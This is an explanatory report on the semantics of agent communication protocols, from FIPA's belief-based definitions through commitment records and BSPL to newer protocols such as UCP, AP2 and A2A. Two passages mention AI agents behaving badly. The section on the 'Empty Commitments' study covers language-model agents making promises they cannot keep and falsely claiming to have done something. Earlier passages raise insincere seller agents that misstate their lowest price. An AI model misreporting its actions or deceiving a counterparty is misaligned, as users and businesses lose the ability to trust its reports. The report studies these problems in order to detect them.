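Suppose a hotel agent informs a planner that a room is free. The hotel agent must believe that the room is free, and it must not believe that the planner already has a view. If it thinks the planner is unsure, it should use `confirm` instead, and if it thinks the planner believes the opposite, it should use `disconfirm`. The message is intended to make the planner believe that the room is free, but FIPA does not guarantee this, because the planner may not trust the hotel agent. The planner can conclude only that the hotel agent believes the room is free and wants the planner to believe it too.

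Taken strictly, the condition about the receiver's view rules out the plainest way to read back an agreed price. Suppose both agents have agreed on a price of 180, and the hotel agent wants to repeat it before charging the card. It can't use `inform`, because it thinks the planner already believes the price is 180, and it can't use `confirm`, because it doesn't think the planner is unsure.

An offer is also a kind of `inform`. By sending `propose`, the seller informs the buyer that it will intend to deliver the plums once the buyer wants it to and the condition holds. The definition describes the seller's future intention but includes no obligation to the buyer.

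FIPA warned developers that using these definitions directly to produce and interpret messages was "an extremely ambitious undertaking". It advised them to follow ready-made interaction protocols, which prescribe the order of messages. Petrova and colleagues write that FIPA's standards failed to reach the scale of the open web. By their count, research on agent communication languages peaked in 2003. Its share of computer science publications that year was less than a third of the share that semantic web services reached in 2008.

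### Checking what a sender believes

Suppose the hotel agent's message was false because the hotel was full. If the agent knew this, it broke the rule for `inform`. But if it relied on an outdated list of bookings, it believed what it sent and obeyed the rule. In both cases, the planner receives the same message and finds the hotel full.

Singh concludes in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that defining messages by agents' beliefs and intentions does not suit most systems in which independent parties build their agents differently, because there is no uniform way to determine those beliefs and intentions. Wooldridge (1999) treats the same difficulty as a testing problem in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*. Checking a message's syntax is trivial, but checking its semantics requires showing that the program never sends `inform` without believing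 the content, and researchers did not know how to attribute the kind of beliefs FIPA uses to a program.

FIPA's standard requires agents that claim to conform to behave according to its definitions, but FIPA admits in the same document that it has not solved the problem of testing whether they do. It also set aside agents that might not want to be sincere. That is a serious omission for commerce, where a seller has a reason to claim that it cannot go below 180 even when it can.

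Wooldridge proposed replacing belief with a notion of knowledge that depends only on program states. A program knows φ if φ is true in every possible state of the whole system in which that program's memory and position in its code are the same as they are now. Suppose the hotel's program has a variable `free_rooms`. If the variable can be positive only when a room is free, the program knows that a room is free whenever it reads a positive number. But if the front desk can give away the last room without updating the variable, the program could read the same positive number when no room is free. It then doesn't know that a room is free, and would break the rule by sending an `inform` message saying that one is.

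This makes conformance provable in principle, but the proof needs a model of every program in the system. A planner dealing with another company's hotel agent could not carry out the proof because it does not have the agent's code. Wooldridge offered the language as a proof of concept.

Singh and Wooldridge were writing about hand-written programs, but their objection seems to apply at least as strongly to agents built on language models. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, still regarded attributing mental states to agents as a basic problem for this type of language. A2A's principle of opaque execution hides an agent's memory and plans from its clients. Even with full access to a model, it may be unclear which belief to attribute to it, because its answers can depend on how a question is worded, as in the test by Shi and colleagues.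 A planner can ask a language model what it believes, which would not have been easy with an older program, but the answer is itself a message, and the planner can't check whether it is sincere.

### A label for a vocabulary

A separate weakness is that the `:ontology` field is only a label. If the buyer doesn't recognize `fruit-market`, it can reply with `not-understood` and give the unknown ontology as the reason. The reply tells the seller that the buyer has not acted on the offer. This is a semantic guarantee, and `not-understood` is the only act that every FIPA agent must implement. But the reply doesn't help the two agents translate between their vocabularies, and FIPA doesn't guarantee that the seller will be able to interpret the reason.

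The guarantee also fails when both agents recognise the label but interpret it differently. For example, the buyer's developer may have loaded an older version of `fruit-market` in which a price applies to the whole lot. FIPA lets agents omit the ontology field where a community is supposed to know the ontology already. It also acknowledges, in its description of the content field, that sender and receiver may interpret some expressions differently.

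Fleming and colleagues propose that agents begin with a handshake in which each lists the vocabularies it supports by name and version. The two then lock in one they share, such as version 2.1 of a travel vocabulary. This would catch the outdated copy of `fruit-market`. If an undefined or ambiguous concept appears later, the agents are supposed to negotiate its meaning. The team tested the protocol with a ready-made schema, so the tests do not show whether two agents could reconcile different schemas.

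*G2CP* (2026), a communication protocol for language-model agents, avoids the problem by having all agents work on one shared graph of entities. Software and human experts decide which names refer to the same entity when they build the graph, and messages then refer to operations on it. This suits a team of agents inside one company better than a buyer and a seller, who would each have to give up their own catalogue.

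### Commitments in place of beliefs

To address the problem of private beliefs, Singh defined messages by their public consequences. Researchers write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), meaning that the debtor promises the creditor the result if the condition holds. Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti (2004) defined a library of communicative acts by their effects on commitments and kept the syntax compatible with FIPA-ACL, so developers could in principle have changed what messages meant without changing their form.

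Suppose that on Monday the seller offers 50 boxes of plums for $250, payable by Tuesday, with delivery by Friday:

| Event in the record | Commitment afterwards | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seller sends the offer on Monday | C(seller, buyer, payment, delivery) | Conditional |
| The buyer pays $250 on Tuesday | C(seller, buyer, true, delivery) | Unconditional |
| The plums arrive on Thursday | None | Discharged |

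The offer lapses on Tuesday night if the buyer doesn't pay, and nobody has broken a promise. If the buyer pays but no plums arrive by Friday, the seller is in breach, and anyone with the record can see it.

A seller that never meant to deliver breaks FIPA's rule on Monday, when it sends the offer, but the buyer can't prove it. The seller doesn't break its commitment until Friday, but the buyer can see that breach. A seller that sincerely intended to deliver but whose lorry breaks down has obeyed FIPA's rule and still broken its commitment. The commitment is the more useful standard for a buyer who has paid $250.

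Commitments also help distinguish a request from an order. A request for an offer commits the planner to nothing, while an order commits it to pay. If the Boston planner had sent an act defined as a request for an offer, the record would have shown that the hotel agent had no basis for charging the card.

They do not fix the meaning of the terms in the promise. If the seller ships one-kilo boxes and the buyer expected ten-kilo boxes, the seller records the commitment as discharged while the buyer records it as violated. The two sides also need a trustworthy record of the delivery, such as the customer receipts that the US Defense Logistics Agency relies on.

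### Protocols that a program can check

Singh later designed BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, which specifies an interaction by the information that each message needs and creates. The sale of plums could look like this:

```
Purchase {
  roles Buyer, Seller
  parameters out ID key, out item, out price,
             out payment, out delivery

  Seller -> Buyer: offer[out ID, out item, out price]
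  Buyer -> Seller: pay[in ID, in item, in price, out payment]
  Seller -> Buyer: deliver[in ID, in item, in payment, out delivery]
}
```

`in` marks information the sender must already have, and `out` marks information it creates by sending the message. The seller can't send `deliver` before the buyer pays, because it doesn't yet have a value for `payment`. Each agent can check this against its own message log without knowing anything about the other's beliefs or code.

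A designer can also check the protocol for safety and liveness before anyone builds an agent. The safety check detects conflicting values. For example, if the buyer could send a counter-offer that also created `price`, one purchase could end up with two prices. The liveness check detects dead ends. If the designer forgot the `pay` message, no purchase could ever finish.

These rules can prevent double payments like the one the traveller made for a flight over MCP. `payment` can have only one value for each purchase `ID`, so a seller can recognise a repeated payment and ignore it. As with an idempotency key, this doesn't work if the buyer's software starts again with a new `ID`.

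BSPL specifies which messages an agent can send, but not which ones it has to send. A seller that takes payment and then sends nothing hasn't violated the protocol above, so designers need to add a commitment on top of it. The checks also treat the values as opaque, so a `deliver` message would pass even if the plums never left the warehouse. Development has continued with *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) and *Strabo* (2026), a declarative approach to specifying and implementing protocols for agentic interaction.

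### Promises by language models

Several studies from 2026 apply the concept of commitments to agents built on language models. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent makes to a user and cannot keep. The agent may lack the capability, be unable to act at the promised time, or promise something that only a third party can do, as in "A colleague will call you back". The study also covers promises the agent could have kept had it made the necessary tool call, and false claims to have done something. A judge can assess all of these by comparing the agent's words with its tools and its calls, without knowing whether the model believed what it wrote.

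*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) studies group chats and argues that who can cancel a public promise should depend on a person's standing in relation to the promise, not on rank. In the sale of plums, the buyer, but not the seller's manager, could presumably release the seller's agent from the delivery. The study also finds that an agent can track its promises in its own ledger and, once it has this rule, does not need an outside source to determine their state.

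*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the record to chains of delegation. Agents keep a graph of which commitments support which others, and change a commitment's status only after verifying the evidence. If a hotel agent violates its commitment to a travel planner, the planner can close that commitment and find another hotel while the agent booking the flight continues. In A2A, by contrast, the remote agent alone decides when a task is completed.

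An A2A task records the request, the reported states and the result, which are part of the record a commitment needs. But `TASK_STATE_WORKING` means only that the agent is processing the task, and no state records that the agent owes the client a particular result by a particular time.

Fleming and colleagues think A2A's requests, status updates and artifacts already correspond to speech acts, and they would add a standard list of acts that includes `PROPOSE`, `ACCEPT` and `COUNTER_PROPOSE`. They don't define what each act commits its sender to, so two companies could still disagree about whether an accepted proposal is binding. AP2 is more definite about purchases, because it requires the merchant to sign a promise to fulfil the basket.

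## Semantic guarantees now being added to agent protocols

Most attempts to add meaning to agent protocols do not change the core of MCP and A2A. Some developers publish vocabularies that many agents can share. Others have agents declare the structure of their data, sign what a user has approved, agree on definitions before starting work, or check the result afterwards. Many of these additions exist only as designs, and few come with figures on how many misunderstandings they prevent.

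### Vocabularies for finding agents

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is a proposed way for agents to search for tools and other agents, much as people search for web pages. A company describes its service in an entry on its own website, and a search service collects the entries. An agent then queries the search service instead of reading every description itself. Bu, Guha and Smith (2026), in *ARD Specification*, made each entry a piece of JSON-LD in August, so that a company can add terms from outside vocabularies. The travel company's entry could include these lines:

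```json
{"@context": {"travel": "https://terms.example/travel#"},
 "travel:servesAirport": ["SPI", "BDL"]}
```

SPI is the airport of Springfield, Illinois, and BDL is the main airport for Springfield, Massachusetts. An agent that needs a flight to BDL could find this company even if the company's description mentions only "flights to many cities", provided the search service recognises the `travel` terms. A service that doesn't recognise these terms keeps them but can't search by them. Bu and colleagues don't specify which vocabularies a service should recognise, but they expect the number to grow.

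ARD covers only the search. *ARD Binding for AGTP* (Hood, 2026) says that ARD advertises capabilities and then "steps out of the way", so the agents communicate over MCP, A2A or another protocol. The traveller's assistant may find the right company and still send it the word "Springfield". The search also doesn't guarantee that an entry is true. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* tells publishers to list only what exists and recommends checking that each address returns the type of document the entry declares, but an entry with a false list of airports would pass that check.

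The August version is still labelled a proposal. In *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*, Google promised support in its Agent Platform "in the coming months".

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) also uses JSON-LD, but for the step after discovery, when one agent reads a description of what another can do. Two agents can therefore match their terms for a hotel, although they may still mean different things by a loosely defined term. VIPS's *Agent Network Protocol (ANP)* lists the protocol's status as "proposed".

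Eclipse LMOS's *Agent Description*, part of an open-source agent platform, extends a W3C format designed for connected devices. It separates an agent's properties, which hold its current state, from the actions it can perform and the events it can report. A hotel agent could list its free rooms as a property and booking as an action, and a planner would know that looking up free rooms shouldn't book one. This addresses misunderstandings about what a request will do, but the description is only the hotel's claim about how its agent behaves.

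W3C has done more to bring people together than to standardise definitions. *Discussion*, a post on one of its mailing lists, proposes combining Schema.org with an ontology for agents. In September 2026 W3C and GS1, the barcode organisation, held a workshop in Zurich on e-commerce for people and AI agents. W3C's *Upcoming* describes it as a place to share experiences, and W3C's *Workshop* lists committee members from Google, OpenAI, Visa and Airbnb. One talk covered the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), and the slides (Handa, 2026) list "fractional quantity units" among the protocol's work on data quality. The phrase refers to one of the clearest semantic guarantees in any current agent protocol.

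### Pounds and kilograms in a shopping protocol

In an example from the checkout rules of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a supplier sells loose fasteners at $12.99 a kilogram. An agent with outdated data thinks the supplier sells them by the pound, and it wants 2.75 lb. Quantities are whole numbers, here in hundredths of a unit, so the agent sends this (with some fields left out):

```json
{"item": {"id": "var_fasteners",
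          "quantity_unit": {"unit": "LBR", "scale": 2}},
 "quantity": 275}
```

The supplier MUST compare the agent's unit with its own. If they differ, it can convert the quantity and attach a warning, or reject the change with an error that names the right unit. Neither side may silently reinterpret the number:

| What the supplier does with 275 | Quantity in the basket | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
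| Converts it visibly | 1.25 kg | $16.24 |
| Rejects it | 1.50 kg, as before | $19.49 |
| Reads it as kilograms, which the rules forbid | 2.75 kg | $35.72 |

The codes LBR (pound) and KGM (kilogram) come from an older standard, Recommendation 20. UN/CEFACT (2008), the United Nations body responsible for EDIFACT, presents it as a single list of unit codes for use worldwide. In Norway's format for electronic delivery notices, *EHF Post-Award G3*, using a unit code that is not on the list is a fatal error.

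The comparison works only if the agent states a unit. An agent that doesn't know the unit is supposed to leave it out. The supplier then reads 275 in kilograms and names the unit in its reply, so an agent that reads the reply can correct the order. The check also fails if the traveller asks for 2.75 pounds and the model writes `KGM`, because the stated unit matches the supplier's and the supplier sells 2.75 kg.

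UCP also makes the agent and the shop agree on which definitions they are using. Each publishes a list of the features it supports, such as checkout, with version dates. The shop keeps the features that appear on both lists and picks the latest version of each that both support. If an agent supports the April and August versions of checkout and a shop supports January and April, they use April. The shop then drops any extension whose parent feature is gone, so it drops a discount extension if neither checkout nor cart remains. According to UCP, the shop repeats the active features in every response.

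An agreed version of a protocol still contains terms that each shop can define for itself. The Universal Commerce Protocol accepts any type of order adjustment, such as a refund, "that makes sense for the merchant's business". The August release also loosened the schema for buyer consent, which moved from fixed fields to a flexible map, according to Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes*.

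It is hard to tell how many shops follow these rules. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) put the number of sites that had adopted the protocol at just 26 in early September, but Shopify announced that its storefronts advertise the August version. The two are probably counting different things. Shopify also said that the features it supports had not changed, so an agent can't infer from the version date that a storefront sells by weight.

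A shop that adopts UCP also has to connect it to its own database. commercetools, which sells e-commerce software, publishes a table that matches UCP's item identifier to its own `sku` field, which holds the shop's stock number. If a shop uses one stock number for both a single bottle and a case, the shared vocabulary won't reveal the problem.

Hotels may get similar rules. UCP's *Announcements* (2026) reports that a group including Booking.com, Expedia, Hilton and Marriott published a first draft for hotel bookings in September. The draft covers prices, availability, guest registration and payment schedules, so it could also specify whether an end date is the last night or the day of departure. The rival Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and Stripe, has its own fields and statuses, so an agent using both protocols needs software to translate between them.

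### Structure that agents declare

A2A lets an agent add features through extensions. The agent lists each extension in its card with a web address and a block of parameters, but A2A doesn't specify what the parameters should contain. To check them, a client needs code written for that extension.

*Extension Manifest Convention* proposes that the developer of an extension publish a `manifest.json` file at the extension's address, with a JSON Schema for the parameters. A client could then read the address from the card, fetch the file and validate the parameters, even for an extension it had never encountered. The file can also hold schemas for the extension's own messages.

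A schema would miss some errors, and the proposal gives an example. An extension for recording consent has a setting, `acceptance_required`, that requires the other agent to accept the terms of use. A card could set it to true without giving an address where the other agent can accept them. Each field would be valid, but the other agent could not comply. To catch such errors, the proposal relies on a second check by a program that the extension's developer supplies.

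The only extensions known to publish such files come from the proposal's own project, and as of the proposal's latest status note, nobody had submitted the idea to A2A's maintainers. The maintainers' framework for governing extensions explicitly left schema validation for future work. MCP's reviewers similarly kept annotations about a tool's effects, such as `destructiveHint`, as untrusted hints.

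At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), two engineers from Huawei want agents to exchange filled-in forms instead of prose. Zhou and Peng (2026), in *Structured Data Schema Interaction Protocol for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, describe these steps:

1. The client asks the server for the form for a particular job, such as booking a flight.
2. The server returns the form. Every field must have a name, a type and a description written for a language model, with accepted values and examples.
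3. The client's model fills in the form from the user's request.
4. The server validates the form and does the work.

This would give A2A skills the input schema they lack. It would also require descriptions, which would help with the thousands of MCP tools that have none.

But the draft's own example contains a small version of the Springfield problem. A user asks for a flight from Beijing to Shanghai, and the model enters `PEK` as the origin. `PEK` is the code for Beijing Capital, one of the city's two large airports, so the form now records a choice the user never made. The field also accepts city names, so it would accept "Springfield".

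Requests that don't fit any other field go into one called `other`. In the example, the user wants a window seat, so the model writes "window seat" there. The server MUST accept a form with this field even if it doesn't support the request, and the rules for the field don't require it to grant the request or report that it can't. Under FHIR's rule for modifier extensions, the server would have to refuse the form or attach a warning.

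The `other` field can also contradict the rest of a valid form. In a photo-editing example, the user wants bigger eyes, but the model sets `eye_enlargement` to false and writes "increase eye size proportionally" in `other`.

Over time, the server can use the field to find out what the form lacks. If many users ask for window seats, for example, the server may propose a new field for seat preference. The draft has no section on tests with real agents. It expires on 24 December 2026 unless Zhou and Peng renew it.

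### A purchase with valid signatures

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates to show what a user authorised. UCP offers AP2 as an extension, which both the agent's platform and the shop have to support. Without it, the user has to complete each purchase personally.

Suppose that the traveller has a meeting in Springfield, Massachusetts, and wants the assistant to buy a ticket as soon as one is available:

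1. The assistant repeats its understanding, as AP2 requires: "One seat to Springfield on 14 December, for at most $300."
2. The traveller approves, which creates an open mandate with these conditions.
3. The travel company offers a seat to Springfield, Illinois, for $180 and signs the basket.
4. The assistant's software compares the basket with the conditions. The city's name and the date match, and the price is under the limit.
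5. The assistant sends a closed mandate for 18000 cents. The signatures are valid and the payment goes through.

| Signed record | What it proves | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open mandate | The traveller approved these conditions | Which Springfield the traveller had in mind |
| Basket | The company promised this seat for $180 | Whether the traveller wants to go there |
| Closed mandate | The payment of $180 has authorisation | Whether the assistant understood the conditions as the traveller did |

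The signatures do prevent other errors. For example, the company can't raise the price to $280 after signing, even though the traveller's limit would allow it.

Nobody catches the wrong city because the sentence in step 1 is too vague. If the assistant had written "Springfield, Illinois", the traveller would probably have objected. If the traveller had approved it anyway, the mandate would at least have shown who made the mistake. A program can check that the traveller signed the sentence, but not whether it was specific enough.

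### Agreeing on meaning before the task

In Agora, proposed in 2024, agents write their own definitions and cite the agreed document by its hash, a short code calculated from the text. Two weather agents could use such a document to specify that temperatures are in Celsius and humidity is a percentage.

If one agent has an older copy of the document, its hash will differ and the other agent will detect the mismatch. FIPA's ontology label did not provide this protection. But matching hashes show only that both agents have the same text. If the document defines a price as "the price of the room", one agent may include tax while the other leaves it out.

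Fleming and colleagues propose a semantic layer that moves most of this work earlier, because the agents select an existing vocabulary during their handshake. Software then checks each message against that vocabulary before the model reads the content. Both agents would need the new software, and each industry would need a vocabulary.

This proposal has been the subject of an experiment, and the flight requests with no stated airline, described earlier, were its smallest part. The rest of the results are less uniform:

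| Test | Model | Guess | Ask in its own words | Semantic layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,172 ambiguous questions | Claude Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| | Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| 830 unambiguous questions | Claude Sonnet | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| | Gemma | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 273 flight requests classed as unambiguous | Claude Sonnet | 23% | 33% | 66% |
| | Gemma | 29% | 52% | 86% |

The layer added 13 to 17 points over guessing on ambiguous questions and nothing on unambiguous ones. Even Sonnet still got nearly half of the ambiguous questions wrong after a scripted responder gave it the right interpretation. The large gains on the last group of flight requests are odd, because the airline was not in doubt there. The fixed queries probably filled in other missing fields, such as the date.

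The layer also seems to have identified ambiguous questions almost perfectly. It averaged 2.00 model calls on the ambiguous questions and 1.00 on the others, so it apparently asked only when it needed to, and every time it did. This is probably because it was given a list of possible readings for each ambiguous question. When Fleming and colleagues hid the list, it made two calls on every question.

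The proposal also includes voting procedures to help large groups of agents reach a common view, but the team did not test them. The team also left security out of scope, so the results don't show what happens if an agent lies about what a term means.

### Checks on the outcome

Agents can also catch a misunderstanding by checking what happened. Semantic web service descriptions were meant to state in logic what must be true before and after an operation. The Universal Commerce Protocol sets simpler conditions based on a checkout's status. An agent may complete a purchase only when the status is `ready_for_complete`, and a completed checkout must contain an order. While the shop is still processing the purchase, its response must not contain an order, so an agent can't mistake an accepted request for a completed purchase.

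Checking the state of the checkout would have helped the traveller who paid twice for a flight over MCP. Under UCP's rules, if the reply to a purchase is lost, the agent should first request the checkout's current state. If the status is `completed`, the ticket exists and the agent need not pay again. If the state doesn't show whether the purchase went through, the agent may repeat the identical request, but only with the same idempotency key. MCP has no field for such a key, but a shop can add this protection by offering UCP over MCP.

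Under the same rules, an agent MAY add up the lines of a bill and compare the sum with the total. If they don't match, the agent MUST NOT complete the purchase by itself. But the check is optional, and an agent that skips it won't detect a mismatch. The shop also supplies both the lines and the total, so a bill for the wrong product can still pass the check.

Developers can use a contract test, which checks that one program treats another's requests as both sides agreed, to look for errors that a single message can't reveal. For example, a developer could order 2.75 lb of the fasteners from a test shop. The shop would pass if it responded with either 1.25 kg and a warning or an error that left the basket unchanged. Any other response would show that the shop doesn't follow the rule on units.

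As a last check by a person, UCP normally requires the agent to hand the purchase over to a "trusted and deterministic UI", where the user reviews the details and places the order. Ordinary software produces this final page, so the model can't paraphrase it. The page must show the lines of the bill unchanged and in the order the shop gave them. In the Boston booking, it could have shown the traveller a total of $414 where the planner had reported $360. Some warnings have stricter rules. For example, if a jar of nut butter contains tree nuts, the allergen warning must appear next to the product, and the agent's software may not hide it.

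Shopify has taken a similar approach to browser agents. Southern (2026), in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*, reports that an agent can update a checkout but can place the order only after the buyer confirms it. The buyer still has to notice any mistake, which is hard when the page lists a flight to "Springfield" without saying which Springfield.

Shops still need to improve before agents can rely on these checks. *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reports that Shopify orders through AI shopping had grown fifteenfold. But the testing company QAwerk found that checkouts, product data and refunds were not ready for agents.

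### How much meaning belongs in the core?

Shopify's *Universal Commerce Protocol* describes a small core, with "core capabilities for what's common and extensions for everything else". A hotel and a hardware shop both take payments, but only the hotel sells rooms by the night, and neither should have to wait for the other's industry to agree on definitions. HL7 version 3 shows the risk of trying to model a whole field first.

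A small core is also easier to change. MCP removed sessions 20 months after its release, and A2A renamed all its task states in version 1.0. Developers who had built detailed definitions on the old versions would have had to revise those definitions.

Fleming and colleagues argue for building meaning into agent protocols now, citing the history of HTTP. HTTP began as a simple way to fetch pages, and developers spent two decades adding state and new commands piece by piece. Fleming and colleagues think agent protocols are at the same early stage and could avoid this. Yuan and colleagues expect homemade workarounds to create a maintenance burden, which is another reason to act early.

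The comparison with HTTP can support either side, since HTTP also became the most widely used protocol of its kind while it was still simple. The stronger argument for acting early is that changes get harder as more companies adopt a standard. UCP's August release broke compatibility with some older schemas. That was a minor nuisance if only a few dozen sites had adopted UCP, but a similar break would be a serious problem for a standard as widespread as HL7 version 2.

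The two camps are closer than they seem, because the semantic layer adds only a way to name a vocabulary and its version, and a standard query for an unclear field. It doesn't define airports or room prices either. Every industry could use these small additions, along with an idempotency key. UCP already has version matching and idempotency keys for shopping. If hospitals and banks each build their own, an agent that works with all of them will have to handle several forms of the same mechanism. If MCP itself had a field for the key, ordinary client software could create and reuse the key without depending on the model to copy it correctly.

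Moving a mechanism into the core doesn't make anyone use it properly, though, as FIPA's ontology field showed. A vocabulary field in MCP or A2A would need a rule requiring receivers to reject versions they don't support, and a conformance test for that rule.
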